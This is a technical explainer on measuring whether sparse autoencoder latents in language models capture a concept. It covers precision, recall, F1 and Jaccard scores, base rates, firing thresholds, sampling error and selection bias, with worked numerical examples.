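# Measuring whether a sparse autoencoder latent captures a concept

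## What it means for a latent to capture a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model or an image model, to break those activations into parts a person can understand. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the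 directions overlap. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers z, usually much longer than x, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training sets the weight matrices W and D and the bias vectors b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the latent fires when that activation is above zero. A latent's row of W determines which inputs make it fire, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its activation.

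Training rewards a close reconstruction and also keeps most of z at zero. Bricken and colleagues kept z sparse by penalizing the size of the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead kept the k largest activations and set the others to zero. L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, can be far smaller than the total number of latents in the SAE. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B has about a million latents and an L0 of 107.

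This training does not specify any concepts, so a person or another language model has to look at a trained latent and decide what it stands for. Many papers obscure this step by using "feature" for both the concept and the learned unit. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for the concept and "latent" for the unit, which is safer because we still have to find out whether the two match.

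Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. If the top twenty all contain a colour word, it becomes "the colour latent". But the list includes only texts on which the latent fired, so it cannot show how often the latent stays at zero on other sentences that contain a colour word, such as one about a red door. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often latents fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. They sampled 10,000 latents from the million-latent SAE, of which 2,061 passed their filters. For each of these, they collected 15 activating snippets, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts made the latent fire. Of the 1,347 latents in this group that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired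 on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Most of these latents did well, but the test is lenient. The new texts imitate texts that already activate the latent, so a latent that covers only half of a concept's range can still pass.

The list is also skewed because it shows only the strongest activations, and weaker ones can be less specific to the concept. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were.

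### The latent as a yes/no classifier

A better test starts from contexts that someone has labelled for the concept, including those on which the latent does not fire. It records whether the latent fires on each context and compares the results with the labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, score latents this way on synthetic data whose true concepts they know. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do so on images that people have annotated. Both count any activation above zero as firing. This ignores how strongly a latent fires, which Klotz and colleagues intend, because they think a latent that encodes several concepts at different strengths should get a worse score.

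Every context falls into one of four groups. The latent fires on true positives (TP), which contain the concept, and on false positives (FP), which do not. It does not fire on false negatives (FN), which contain the concept, or on true negatives (TN), which do not. The number of contexts in each group determines four scores.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of concept-positive contexts on which the latent fires.
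- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the latent's firing set (all the contexts on which it fires) that contains the concept.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Jaccard index = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap between the firing set and the concept-positive set, divided by everything that lies in either. Papers on vision models often call it IoU, for "intersection over union".

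The following example illustrates the scores with invented numbers. A test set has 100,000 tokens, 1,000 of which name a colour. Two latents look like colour latents to someone who has read the texts that activate them most strongly.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which it fires | 720 | 5,000 |
| True positives | 680 | 950 |
| False positives | 40 | 4,050 |
| False negatives | 320 | 50 |
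| True negatives | 98,960 | 94,950 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.944 | 0.19 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Jaccard index | 0.654 | 0.188 |

When latent A fires, the token almost certainly names a colour, but the latent misses nearly a third of the colour words. Latent B fires on nearly all of them, but also on more than 4,000 other tokens. Someone who wants to collect every mention of a colour, and has time to sort the results, would use B, but treating each firing as a sign of a colour word requires A.

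Recall and precision can each be misleading alone. A latent that fires on all 100,000 tokens has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.01. The arithmetic mean of the two is 0.505, but F1 is 0.02 because it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower number. F1 and the Jaccard index (J) are related by F1 = 2J / (1 + J), so they always rank latents in the same order and the choice between them is a matter of preference.

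None of the four scores uses the true negatives, because colour words are only 1% of the tokens. A latent that never fires is right on 99% of tokens, so by plain accuracy it would beat latent B, which is right on 95.9%.

### Origins of the test

Comparisons of this sort are older than SAEs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, trace the use of the Jaccard index on single neurons in vision models back to work from 2017. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early, detailed comparison for SAE latents. They had no labelled data, so for each concept they built a proxy, a formula that estimates how much more likely a string is under the concept than in the dataset at large. This works well for Arabic script because its characters occupy fixed blocks of the Unicode standard. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens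 on which their Arabic-script latent fired, a precision of 0.81.

Bricken and colleagues measured recall less exactly. They reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the proxy over 40 million tokens, but this number reflects both false positives and misses. In one sample, the latent missed five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and another Arabic-script latent fired on each of them. They prioritised precision because they were mainly worried about latents that, like many neurons, respond to several unrelated things. They also state that they picked these latents because they were easy to analyse. Most concepts have no Unicode block, and they give text about fantasy games as an example of a harder case.

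They call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". In medical statistics, however, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly classifies as negative, TN / (TN + FP). By that formula latent B scores 0.96, even though four of every five of its firings are false positives.

A year later Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked whether a latent has a simple explanation that is "both necessary and sufficient" for its activation. If the concept is sufficient, the latent fires on every context that contains it, so there are no false negatives and recall is 1. If the concept is necessary, the latent fires only on contexts that contain it, so there are no false positives and precision is 1. When both conditions hold, the latent fires on exactly the contexts that contain the concept.

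Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that was too broad, covering every instance of "stop". They say such explanations have good recall and poor precision. The terms are reversed under the definitions above, where the latent has high precision and low recall as a detector of the word "stop".

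### When precision and recall trade places

The two descriptions are consistent, but they treat different things as the prediction. Precision divides the number of true positives by the number of cases the predictor marks as positive, and recall divides it by the number of cases that are actually positive. In the definitions above, the latent is the predictor and the label is the truth. Gao and colleagues ask how well an explanation predicts the latent's firing, so the explanation is the predictor and the latent is the truth. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall.

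Oikarinen and colleagues also use this second convention. Their "precision" is the number of inputs on which the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number of inputs on which the concept is present. For latent A that is 680 / 1,000, or 0.68, which is recall as defined above. Their "recall" for the same latent would be 680 / 720, or 0.944.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate their scores with six pictures of animals and a neuron that fires only on the three pets. For the explanation "animal", they report a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. If the neuron is instead treated as a detector of animals, its precision is 1, because everything it fires on is an animal, and its recall is 0.5, because it misses half of them. They call the choice of convention arbitrary and note that the literature is divided. F1 and the Jaccard index are the same under both conventions because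 they count false positives and false negatives equally. Precision and recall are best identified by what their formulas divide by, rather than by name.

### Detecting, carrying and steering

Someone who calls a unit "the colour latent" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the latent detects colour words, firing in exactly the contexts that contain one. The second is that later layers depend on what the latent represents when they use the fact that a word names a colour. The third is that a person can steer the model with it, making the model write about colours by raising the latent's activation. Recall, precision, F1 and the Jaccard index test only the first claim.

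Even detection results depend on the test data. Klotz and colleagues warn that a latent can match an attribute because the attribute often occurs with something else, or because of background cues. If most of the colour words in a test set came from clothing catalogues, a latent for clothing might score well on colour.

A latent can detect a concept well without always carrying it, because an SAE's encoder determines when the latent fires and its decoder direction determines what the latent contributes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The best detector of words that begin with S has an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short" and so contributes nothing there, although the model can spell that word. For this word, the first-letter information is carried by a latent that responds to variants of "short", which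 nobody would have picked as a letter detector. Setting that latent's activation to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. Chanin and colleagues call this pattern feature absorption.

Bricken and colleagues also saw the need for separate evidence, because an SAE learns only from activations and a latent might reflect a regularity in the training text that the model never uses. They removed the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and reported that the effect on the output matched their interpretation of the latent.

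A latent that detects a concept may not be good for steering the model towards it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each latent two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's top-firing tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder direction most promotes. The output score measures how far amplifying the latent moves the model's next-token probabilities towards those promoted tokens. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high in the early layers and output scores in the late ones.

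Their input score is not recall or precision, so the result does not directly show that a latent with a high F1 steers badly. Their examples do show that a latent's input score can be a poor guide to how well it steers. A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but moderate amplification did not steer the text towards the word, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

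## Building the labelled contexts and setting the firing threshold

A latent's recall and precision depend on the test set and on the rule for what counts as firing. Latent A, the narrower of the two colour latents above, has a precision of 0.94 on text in which 1% of tokens name a colour, but its precision would be about 0.63 if colour words were ten times rarer. So before computing scores, a tester has to decide what one context is, where its label comes from, which contexts serve as negatives, and how high an activation must be to count as firing.

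### Tokens, passages and documents

An SAE usually gives each latent one activation per token, so the token is the natural unit for a concept that belongs to single words. In their first-letter study, Chanin and colleagues used single tokens made of English letters, with an optional leading space, and read the latents' activations at those tokens. Words that the tokenizer splits need a labelling rule, because the choice affects recall. If "turquoise" becomes three tokens and a latent fires only on the last, its recall on that word is 1/3 when each token has its own label and 1 when the whole word is one context.

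Other concepts belong to a longer stretch of text. Spam, for example, is a label for a whole email, so the tester has to turn hundreds of activations into one yes or no. One way is to use only the activation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its main tests on 113 labelled datasets, with prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Those tests trained linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations), which can learn whatever is available at that position. The method can be harsh on a single latent, because a colour latent that fires on "red" mid-sentence but not on the final full stop would count as a miss.

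The common alternative is to take the latent's maximum activation over the passage, so that it counts as firing on the passage if it fires on any token. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for documents, keeping each latent's highest activation and converting it to a yes or no.

Taking the maximum raises recall, because a passage that mentions the concept several times gives the latent several chances to fire. Latent A fires on 68% of colour words. If its misses were independent, it would fire at least once in 97% of passages with three colour words (1 − 0.32³). But taking the maximum also raises the number of false positives, because the latent can fire wrongly on any other token. Latent A's false-positive rate, the share of negative contexts on which it fires, is 40 / 99,000, or 0.04% per token. If these errors were also independent,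 it would fire on 4% of 100-token passages that contain no colour word, and on 18% of 500-token ones. Latent B's rate is 4.1% per token, so it would fire on 98% of the 100-token passages, which makes it nearly useless as a passage detector.

False alarms tend to cluster, so these passage rates, which assume independence, are probably too high. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), a study of speech and sound recognition, reports that a false alarm usually spans several neighbouring frames of a recording. It also shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. If 130 frames each have a 2% probability of containing a certain speech sound, the assumption gives a 93% probability that at least one of them does. Measuring the false-positive rate on whole passages is safer than calculating it from the token rate.

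The best reading for trained classifiers varies between tasks. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested the detection of false statements in model answers and found that the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The paper attributes this to the maximum preserving a strong activation even when most tokens lack the feature. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared three readings on company topics. The last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content, although the maximum was more sensitive to outliers.

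For a single latent, the choice between maximum, mean and sum matters only if the cutoff is above zero. Activations are never negative, so a single positive activation anywhere in the context makes all three positive.

A tester can also require more evidence to offset the extra chances a latent has to fire when several tokens are checked. In one of their analyses, Jiang and colleagues counted a document only if more than one of its tokens activated the latent. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for latents that fire consistently when a model speaks as an assistant or a fictional character. It kept latents that were active in at least 40% of samples at positions that occur once per sample. For the words "you" and "I", which can occur several times, it counted a firing at any occurrence and raised the requirement to 60%.

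Another solution is to train the SAE on longer units. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. On documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, these SAEs identified high-level concepts more reliably than a per-token SAE with activations summed over the document. The evidence is a set of example results, so it is suggestive at best.

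### Sources of labels

Labelling by rule takes the least work and is sometimes the most accurate method. A short program can find a token's first letter without error. Labels are equally certain in synthetic data such as that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, which has 16,384 known features. Most concepts have no exact rule. A list of colour words would label the surname "Brown" as a colour and miss "vermilion" if nobody had thought to include it. These mistakes recur on the same words, so collecting more text does not average them out. A latent that correctly ignores the surname would be scored as a false negative every time the name appeared.

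Human annotators can use context to tell whether a word is a surname or a colour, but they are slow and expensive, overlook things, and disagree about borderline cases. Written instructions help because annotators need to know beforehand whether "red tape" or "the Greens" counts as naming a colour. Labels in existing datasets also need checking. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to look for problems in their datasets, and found that simpler methods without an SAE could also find them.

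A fair check of the labels covers the contexts on which the latent and the label disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements biases the labels towards the latent, because every correction turns an apparent error by the latent into a success, while mistakes that the latent and the label share go uncorrected.

Language models can label far more text than people can. Jiang and colleagues used one to judge whether documents had a given property, though they note that this becomes expensive at scale and that the labels can depend on the wording of the prompt. The model's false-positive rate matters most when the concept is rare. If a model found all 1,000 colour words in the set of 100,000 tokens but wrongly labelled 1% of the other tokens as colour words, it would add 990 false positives. It would be right on 99% of tokens, yet nearly half of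 its positive labels would be wrong. People therefore need to check a sample of its positive labels separately from its negative ones.

A correct label may still be the wrong standard if the model did not recognise the concept. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, wanted their probes to detect what the model believed, so they kept only examples that the model classified correctly. For spam, they asked the model about each email. They kept a spam email only if "Yes" scored higher than "No", and a normal email only if "No" scored higher. They call this cutoff permissive because it keeps cases on which the model was nearly undecided. The filter makes a latent's failure to fire on a positive example better evidence of a gap in the SAE, because the model seems to have had the information. But it also removes the hardest cases, so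 the measured recall applies only to contexts that the model can classify correctly.

They also had a language model write new spam from a few real examples, but some of the results were very similar to one another. Near-copies add little information to a test set, so fifty of them are closer to one positive context than to fifty.

### Choosing the negatives

Negatives drawn from random text show how often the latent fires by mistake in ordinary use, provided the text is the kind the latent will be used on. But they are a weak test of what the latent responds to, because most random tokens have nothing to do with colour. Even a latent for visual description in general would fire on almost none of them.

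Near misses separate such neighbouring concepts. For colour, they include "striped", "shiny" and "pale", which describe how something looks without naming a colour. For images, Klotz and colleagues made near misses by building pairs that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped. Since the rest of the picture stays the same, a latent's activation should change between the two images if it tracks the pattern, but not if it responds to the bird or the background.

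Other negatives share the concept's surface form without its meaning. For a colour concept, the surname "Brown" and the "red" in "reduce" can reveal a latent that responds to spelling. Rewording a positive context shows whether a latent depends on the original words. Danilov and colleagues replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" in their role-play prompts and dropped latents that stopped firing. The section on precision reports experiments with surface cues.

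Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of SAEs for language in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and graded the types of evidence for a latent's description. They rate selected activating examples alone as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate, and tests with hard negatives and counterexamples as stronger.

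Hard negatives should be scored separately from random text. Suppose a tester adds 1,000 surnames like "Brown" to the colour test and latent A fires on 200 of them. Its precision falls from 0.94 to 0.74 (680 / 920), although neither the latent nor ordinary text has changed. Reporting separate false-positive rates, 0.04% on random text and 20% on colour surnames, is more informative. The random-text rate predicts performance in use, and the surname rate identifies a weakness.

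### The base rate

Even with perfect labels and random negatives, precision depends on the base rate, the share of contexts that contain the concept. Let r be the recall, f the false-positive rate and p the base rate. A share rp of all contexts consists of true positives, and a share f(1 − p) consists of false positives. Precision is the first divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

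*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that precision collapses for rare events unless the false-positive rate is very low. This table shows the effect for the two colour latents. Each latent's r and f stay fixed, and only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Precision, latent A | Precision, latent B | F1, latent A | F1, latent B |
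|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

On a balanced test set, with as many positives as negatives, latent B looks like an excellent colour detector and has a higher F1 than latent A. At the natural rate of 1% positives, latent A has a much higher F1. Selecting a latent by its F1 on a balanced test set can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

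Balanced sets are common because they need fewer contexts, and some scores do not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. Kantamneni and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested on balanced data, and reported AUC and recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both scores are fair for comparing classifiers, but they can make a detector for a rare concept look better than it is. If a concept appears in 0.1% of contexts, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of only 0.09.

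Concepts differ widely in how often they occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the base firing probabilities of their synthetic features between 0.05% and 40%. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, so even their lowest share was five times that in the colour example.

A tester can still collect extra positives to save labelling. The tester can measure recall on the positives and the false-positive rate on a separate sample of random negatives, then put the natural base rate into the formula. This works only if both samples represent natural text. If the extra positives came from clothing catalogues, for example, the measured recall would apply to clothing catalogues and might not hold for natural text in general.

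### When a latent counts as firing

The usual threshold is zero, as in the scores so far. In a standard SAE, a latent contributes to the reconstruction only when its activation is above zero. This threshold needs no tuning and applies to every latent in the same way. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that activations of different latents are not necessarily on the same scale, so a fixed positive cutoff, such as 1, could be stricter for some latents than for others.

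Raising the threshold can only shrink the firing set, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because weak activations tend to be less specific, as with the Arabic-script latent described earlier. Suppose a higher threshold leaves latent B with 800 of its 950 true positives and 300 of its 4,050 false positives. Its recall falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its precision rises from 0.19 to 0.73, and its F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.76, close to latent A's 0.79. A latent that detects a concept poorly at a threshold of zero may therefore detect it well at a higher one. But picking a threshold for its score fits it to the data, so the tester must pick it on the selection set and measure the result on separate data.

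Setting the threshold at zero also affects the results, because training influences how easily latents rise above it. Chanin and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, where few latents fire at once, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Two latents may therefore score differently partly because their SAEs differ in sparsity.

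TopK SAEs, such as those of Gao and colleagues, let at most k latents fire on each token, so a latent can have a positive score and still not fire because k others scored higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "rank interference" in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Rank interference can cause misses, but the result for a given token is reproducible.

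BatchTopK SAEs lose this reproducibility during training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch, so the SAE keeps the n × k largest activations across n tokens. This lets it use many latents on a complicated token and few on a simple one. However, whether a latent fires on a token then depends on the other tokens in the batch, so the latent has no definite firing set until someone fixes the cutoff. For example, a colour latent with an activation of 2.1 on "red" fires in a batch where the smallest activation kept is 1.8, but not in one where many stronger activations raise that cutoff to 2.4.

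After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch-dependent cutoff with one global threshold. They take the smallest positive activation in each of a number of batches, average these values, and set every activation below the average to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes a global threshold as the way these SAEs run after training. A tester who uses the global threshold gets the same result for a token whichever batch it is in.

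Using one threshold for all latents makes firing reproducible, but it may suit some latents better than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent during training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that these thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose, and takes this as support for its hypothesis that separate thresholds help JumpReLU SAEs handle a high L0. This is a reason to consider per-latent thresholds for BatchTopK SAEs too, but the hypothesis is about training and does not show that adding thresholds afterwards improves detection.

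*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) gives a three-step procedure for setting firing thresholds. Levinson needed stable firing decisions to count how often pairs of latents fire together in BatchTopK SAEs, including one with 20,480 latents for GPT-2 large.

1. Run the SAE in its BatchTopK form on 5 million tokens and record the share of tokens on which each latent fires.
2. For each latent, find the threshold at which the share of tokens with a higher pre-activation (its value before the top-k selection) matches that firing rate as closely as possible.
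3. Fix these thresholds. From then on, a latent fires on a token exactly when its pre-activation there exceeds its own threshold.

If latent A came from such an SAE and fired on 0.72% of the 5 million calibration tokens, as in the example, it would fire on 36,000 of them. The tester would sort the latent's pre-activations on all 5 million tokens and set the threshold just below the 36,000th largest. After calibration, Levinson applied the fixed thresholds to 35 million tokens.

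Levinson calls this an "equal-error-rate" criterion, a term that usually means a classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. Here, the procedure uses no concept labels and instead matches the number of firings before and after calibration, so the fixed threshold adds as many firings as it removes. It therefore reproduces how often a latent fired under the batch rule, but cannot show whether that rate was right for the concept. It is also less reliable for rare latents, because a latent that fires once per million tokens would fire about five times in the calibration data, too few to set a threshold with confidence.

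### Sampling error

A score from a finite test set is an estimate. For a recall r measured on n independent positive contexts, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Latent A's recall of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 positives and 13 points with 50. With 50 positives, a latent whose true recall is 0.60 could easily score 0.68. The margin depends on the number of positives, so a large dataset with few of them can still give a poor estimate of recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample needs about a million tokens to yield 1,000 positives.

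Kantamneni and colleagues had at least 100 test examples per dataset and 1,945 on average. A balanced set of 100 has 50 positives, which gives a margin of error of 13 points for a latent like A. Sets this small are more useful for averaging over many datasets, which was the researchers' main interest, than for judging one latent.

Estimating precision also requires enough negatives, especially when false positives are rare. Latent A fires on 0.04% of negative tokens, so we expect 0.4 false positives in a sample of 1,000 negatives. About two samples in three would contain none, making the latent's precision look perfect. The margin formula gives a margin of zero when the observed rate is zero, so the "rule of three" is a better guide. Under this rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n after no errors in n independent trials. For 1,000 negatives that is 0.3%, which would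 give a precision of 0.70 at a recall of 0.68 and a base rate of 1%.

All these margins assume independent contexts, but tokens from the same document are not independent. An article about paint may repeat "magenta" thirty times, and a latent that misses it once will probably miss it again. Suppose the 1,000 colour words come from 100 documents with ten each, and the correlation between hits in the same document is 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the 1,000 words carry about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3 points to almost 6.

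Resampling whole documents, a form of bootstrapping, accounts for the similarity of tokens within a document. From a test set of 500 documents, the tester draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes recall and precision on all their tokens. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each score. The tester should resample near-duplicate documents as one group. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors in a model's reasoning, also keeps related examples together when splitting data for training and testing. It holds out entire base problems so that no template or near-copy appears in both sets.

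To compare two latents, the tester should resample the documents repeatedly, score both latents on each resample, and record the difference. Some documents are hard for both latents, and using the same documents for both keeps that shared difficulty from obscuring the difference between them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports paired bootstrap intervals of this kind for differences between ways of reading a probe.

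## Choosing candidate latents and scoring them on separate data

An SAE may have a million latents, so a tester with a set of labelled contexts must first find the few worth scoring. The usual approach is to compare every latent with the labels and keep the one that matches best. This search also favours latents that match those particular contexts by chance, so the chosen latent's score on them is too high. The tester therefore needs a selection set to choose the latent and a separate test set to score it.

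### Ways to choose a latent

The most direct method is to compute F1 for every latent on the selection set and keep the latent with the highest score, as Klotz and colleagues do for each annotated attribute of their images. Selection then uses the same measure as the final score, so it depends on the base rate in the same way. On a balanced selection set, even a latent that fires on every example has an F1 of 0.67, so a tester who needs a detector for ordinary text should calculate F1 at the natural base rate.

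Another method picks the latent whose mean activation on the positives most exceeds its mean activation on the negatives. It needs no threshold and, unlike F1, takes account of activation strength. However, it favours latents with large activations. Suppose latents C and D never fire on negatives. C has an activation of 50 on 10% of the positives, for a mean of 5, while D has an activation of 2 on 95% of them, for a mean of 1.9. The method picks C, which misses 90% of the positives. Dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation within the two groups ranks D first, with a score of about 6 to C's 0.5.

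Klotz and colleagues also tried choosing, for each attribute, the latent whose raw activations correlated best with the labels, then computing F1 from its firing. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object, latents chosen this way from trained SAEs scored higher than latents chosen from an SAE with random weights. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes, the trained SAEs' latents scored lower. The test puts this method at a disadvantage, because the final F1 does not measure activation strength. Still, a tester who wants to report F1 on firing should be careful about choosing latents by another measure.

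A linear probe offers a way to choose without looking at firing at all. The tester fits a logistic regression to the network's activations on the selection set, which gives a direction p that separates positives from negatives. The tester then compares p with each latent's encoder row w:

cos(w, p) = (w · p) / (|w| |p|)

The tester picks the latent with the highest cosine similarity. This comparison uses only the weights, so the tester does not have to run the SAE on the selection set. But it leaves out the encoder's bias and the firing threshold, so the tester may pick a latent that is aligned with the right direction but rarely fires.

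One-latent sparse probing fits a logistic regression to the latents' activations instead of the network's. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to zero, and the tester keeps the latent with the largest positive weight. The regression fits all the latents together, so each latent's weight depends on what the others cover. If two latents fire on nearly the same words, the penalty may leave one with almost no weight, although either would work alone. The method can also keep several latents for a concept that no single latent covers.

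Chanin and colleagues compared the probe-cosine method with one-latent sparse probing on first letters, using Gemma Scope SAEs from layers 0 to 9. The latents chosen by the two methods had nearly identical mean F1 scores. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest, and Chanin and colleagues think any reasonable method would probably find the same ones. They used the cosine for their main results because it is simpler and needs less computation.

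This agreement may not extend to concepts that lack an obvious candidate latent. Even among the letters, one SAE had separate latents for lower-case and capital L, and two methods could easily choose different ones. When the methods disagree, a tester can score each method's best latent on the test set, provided the list of latents is final before the test begins.

### Why the winner's score is too high

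Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general definition of the problem. Let φᵢ be the score of latent i on the data at hand, and let μᵢ be its true value, the average score it would get on many fresh datasets of the same kind. Let T be the latent that the tester picks after seeing the scores. The selection bias is the expected gap between the winner's score and its true value:

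bias = E[φ_T − μ_T]

If the tester names a latent before seeing any data, the expected gap is zero because chance errors average out. Searching for the highest score favors latents whose scores were raised by chance, so the gap is positive on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The bias can be large enough to make an unrelated latent appear to capture the concept. Suppose a tester has 20 documents that mention a colour, 20 that do not, and an SAE with 16,384 latents. None of the latents is related to colour. Each one fires on any given document with probability 0.2, independently of the label and the other latents.

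- The probability that a given latent fires on at least 10 of the 20 positives is 0.0026.
- The probability that it fires on at most 2 of the 20 negatives is 0.206.
- The probability of both is 0.0026 × 0.206, or about 0.00053.
- Among 16,384 latents, the expected number that do both is about 8.8.

About nine latents will therefore have a recall of at least 0.5 and a precision of at least 0.83 (10 / 12). On new documents, each has an expected recall of 0.2, because it fires on a fifth of all documents, and an expected precision of 0.5, because half of the documents are positive. On natural text in which 1% of documents mention a colour, its precision would be 0.01.

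The best of the 16,384 latents typically fires on about 11 positives and one negative, which gives an F1 of about 0.69. Its true F1 is 0.29, so the selection bias is about 0.4. Reading the 12 documents on which this latent fires would not reveal the overestimate either, because 11 of them mention a colour.

More data quickly removes these false candidates, and a larger dictionary adds more. The table gives the expected number of meaningless latents that meet the same standard as before, firing on at least half of the positives and at most a tenth of the negatives.

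| Latents in the SAE | 20 positives, 20 negatives | 30 positives, 30 negatives | 50 positives, 50 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 16,384 | 8.8 | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| 1,048,576 | 561 | 30 | 0.11 |

Going from 20 documents of each kind to 50 cuts the number by a factor of more than 5,000, while making the dictionary 64 times larger multiplies it by 64. Searching more layers also adds candidates. An SAE of 16,384 latents at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers gives 425,984 candidates, and trying several thresholds for each latent adds more.

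Russo and Zou prove a general limit on the bias. It depends on the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how much the choice depends on noise in the data. With m candidates this can never exceed log m (the natural logarithm). For a score that averages n independent results, the limit is therefore at most

σ √(2 log m / n)

where σ describes the spread of a single result and is at most 0.5 for a yes/no outcome such as whether the latent fires. For recall on 20 positives with 16,384 candidates, the limit is 0.49. In the example, picking the latent with the highest recall gives a bias of about 0.40, so the limit is not far off. It rises to 0.59 with a million latents and falls to 0.10 with 16,384 latents and 500 positives.

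The bias in a score grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Russo and Zou also give a limit for the average score of the m₀ best candidates, in which log(m / m₀) replaces log m. Averaging the ten best of 16,384 latents lowers the limit by only 13%, so it offers little protection against the bias.

Selection inflates a strong latent's score less. Suppose the same dictionary also contains a real colour latent with a true recall of 0.68 and almost no false positives. Its F1 on the 40 documents would be about 0.81, and any of the meaningless latents would score that high in only about one search in a thousand. The search would usually select the real latent because it is better, so its score would need little correction.

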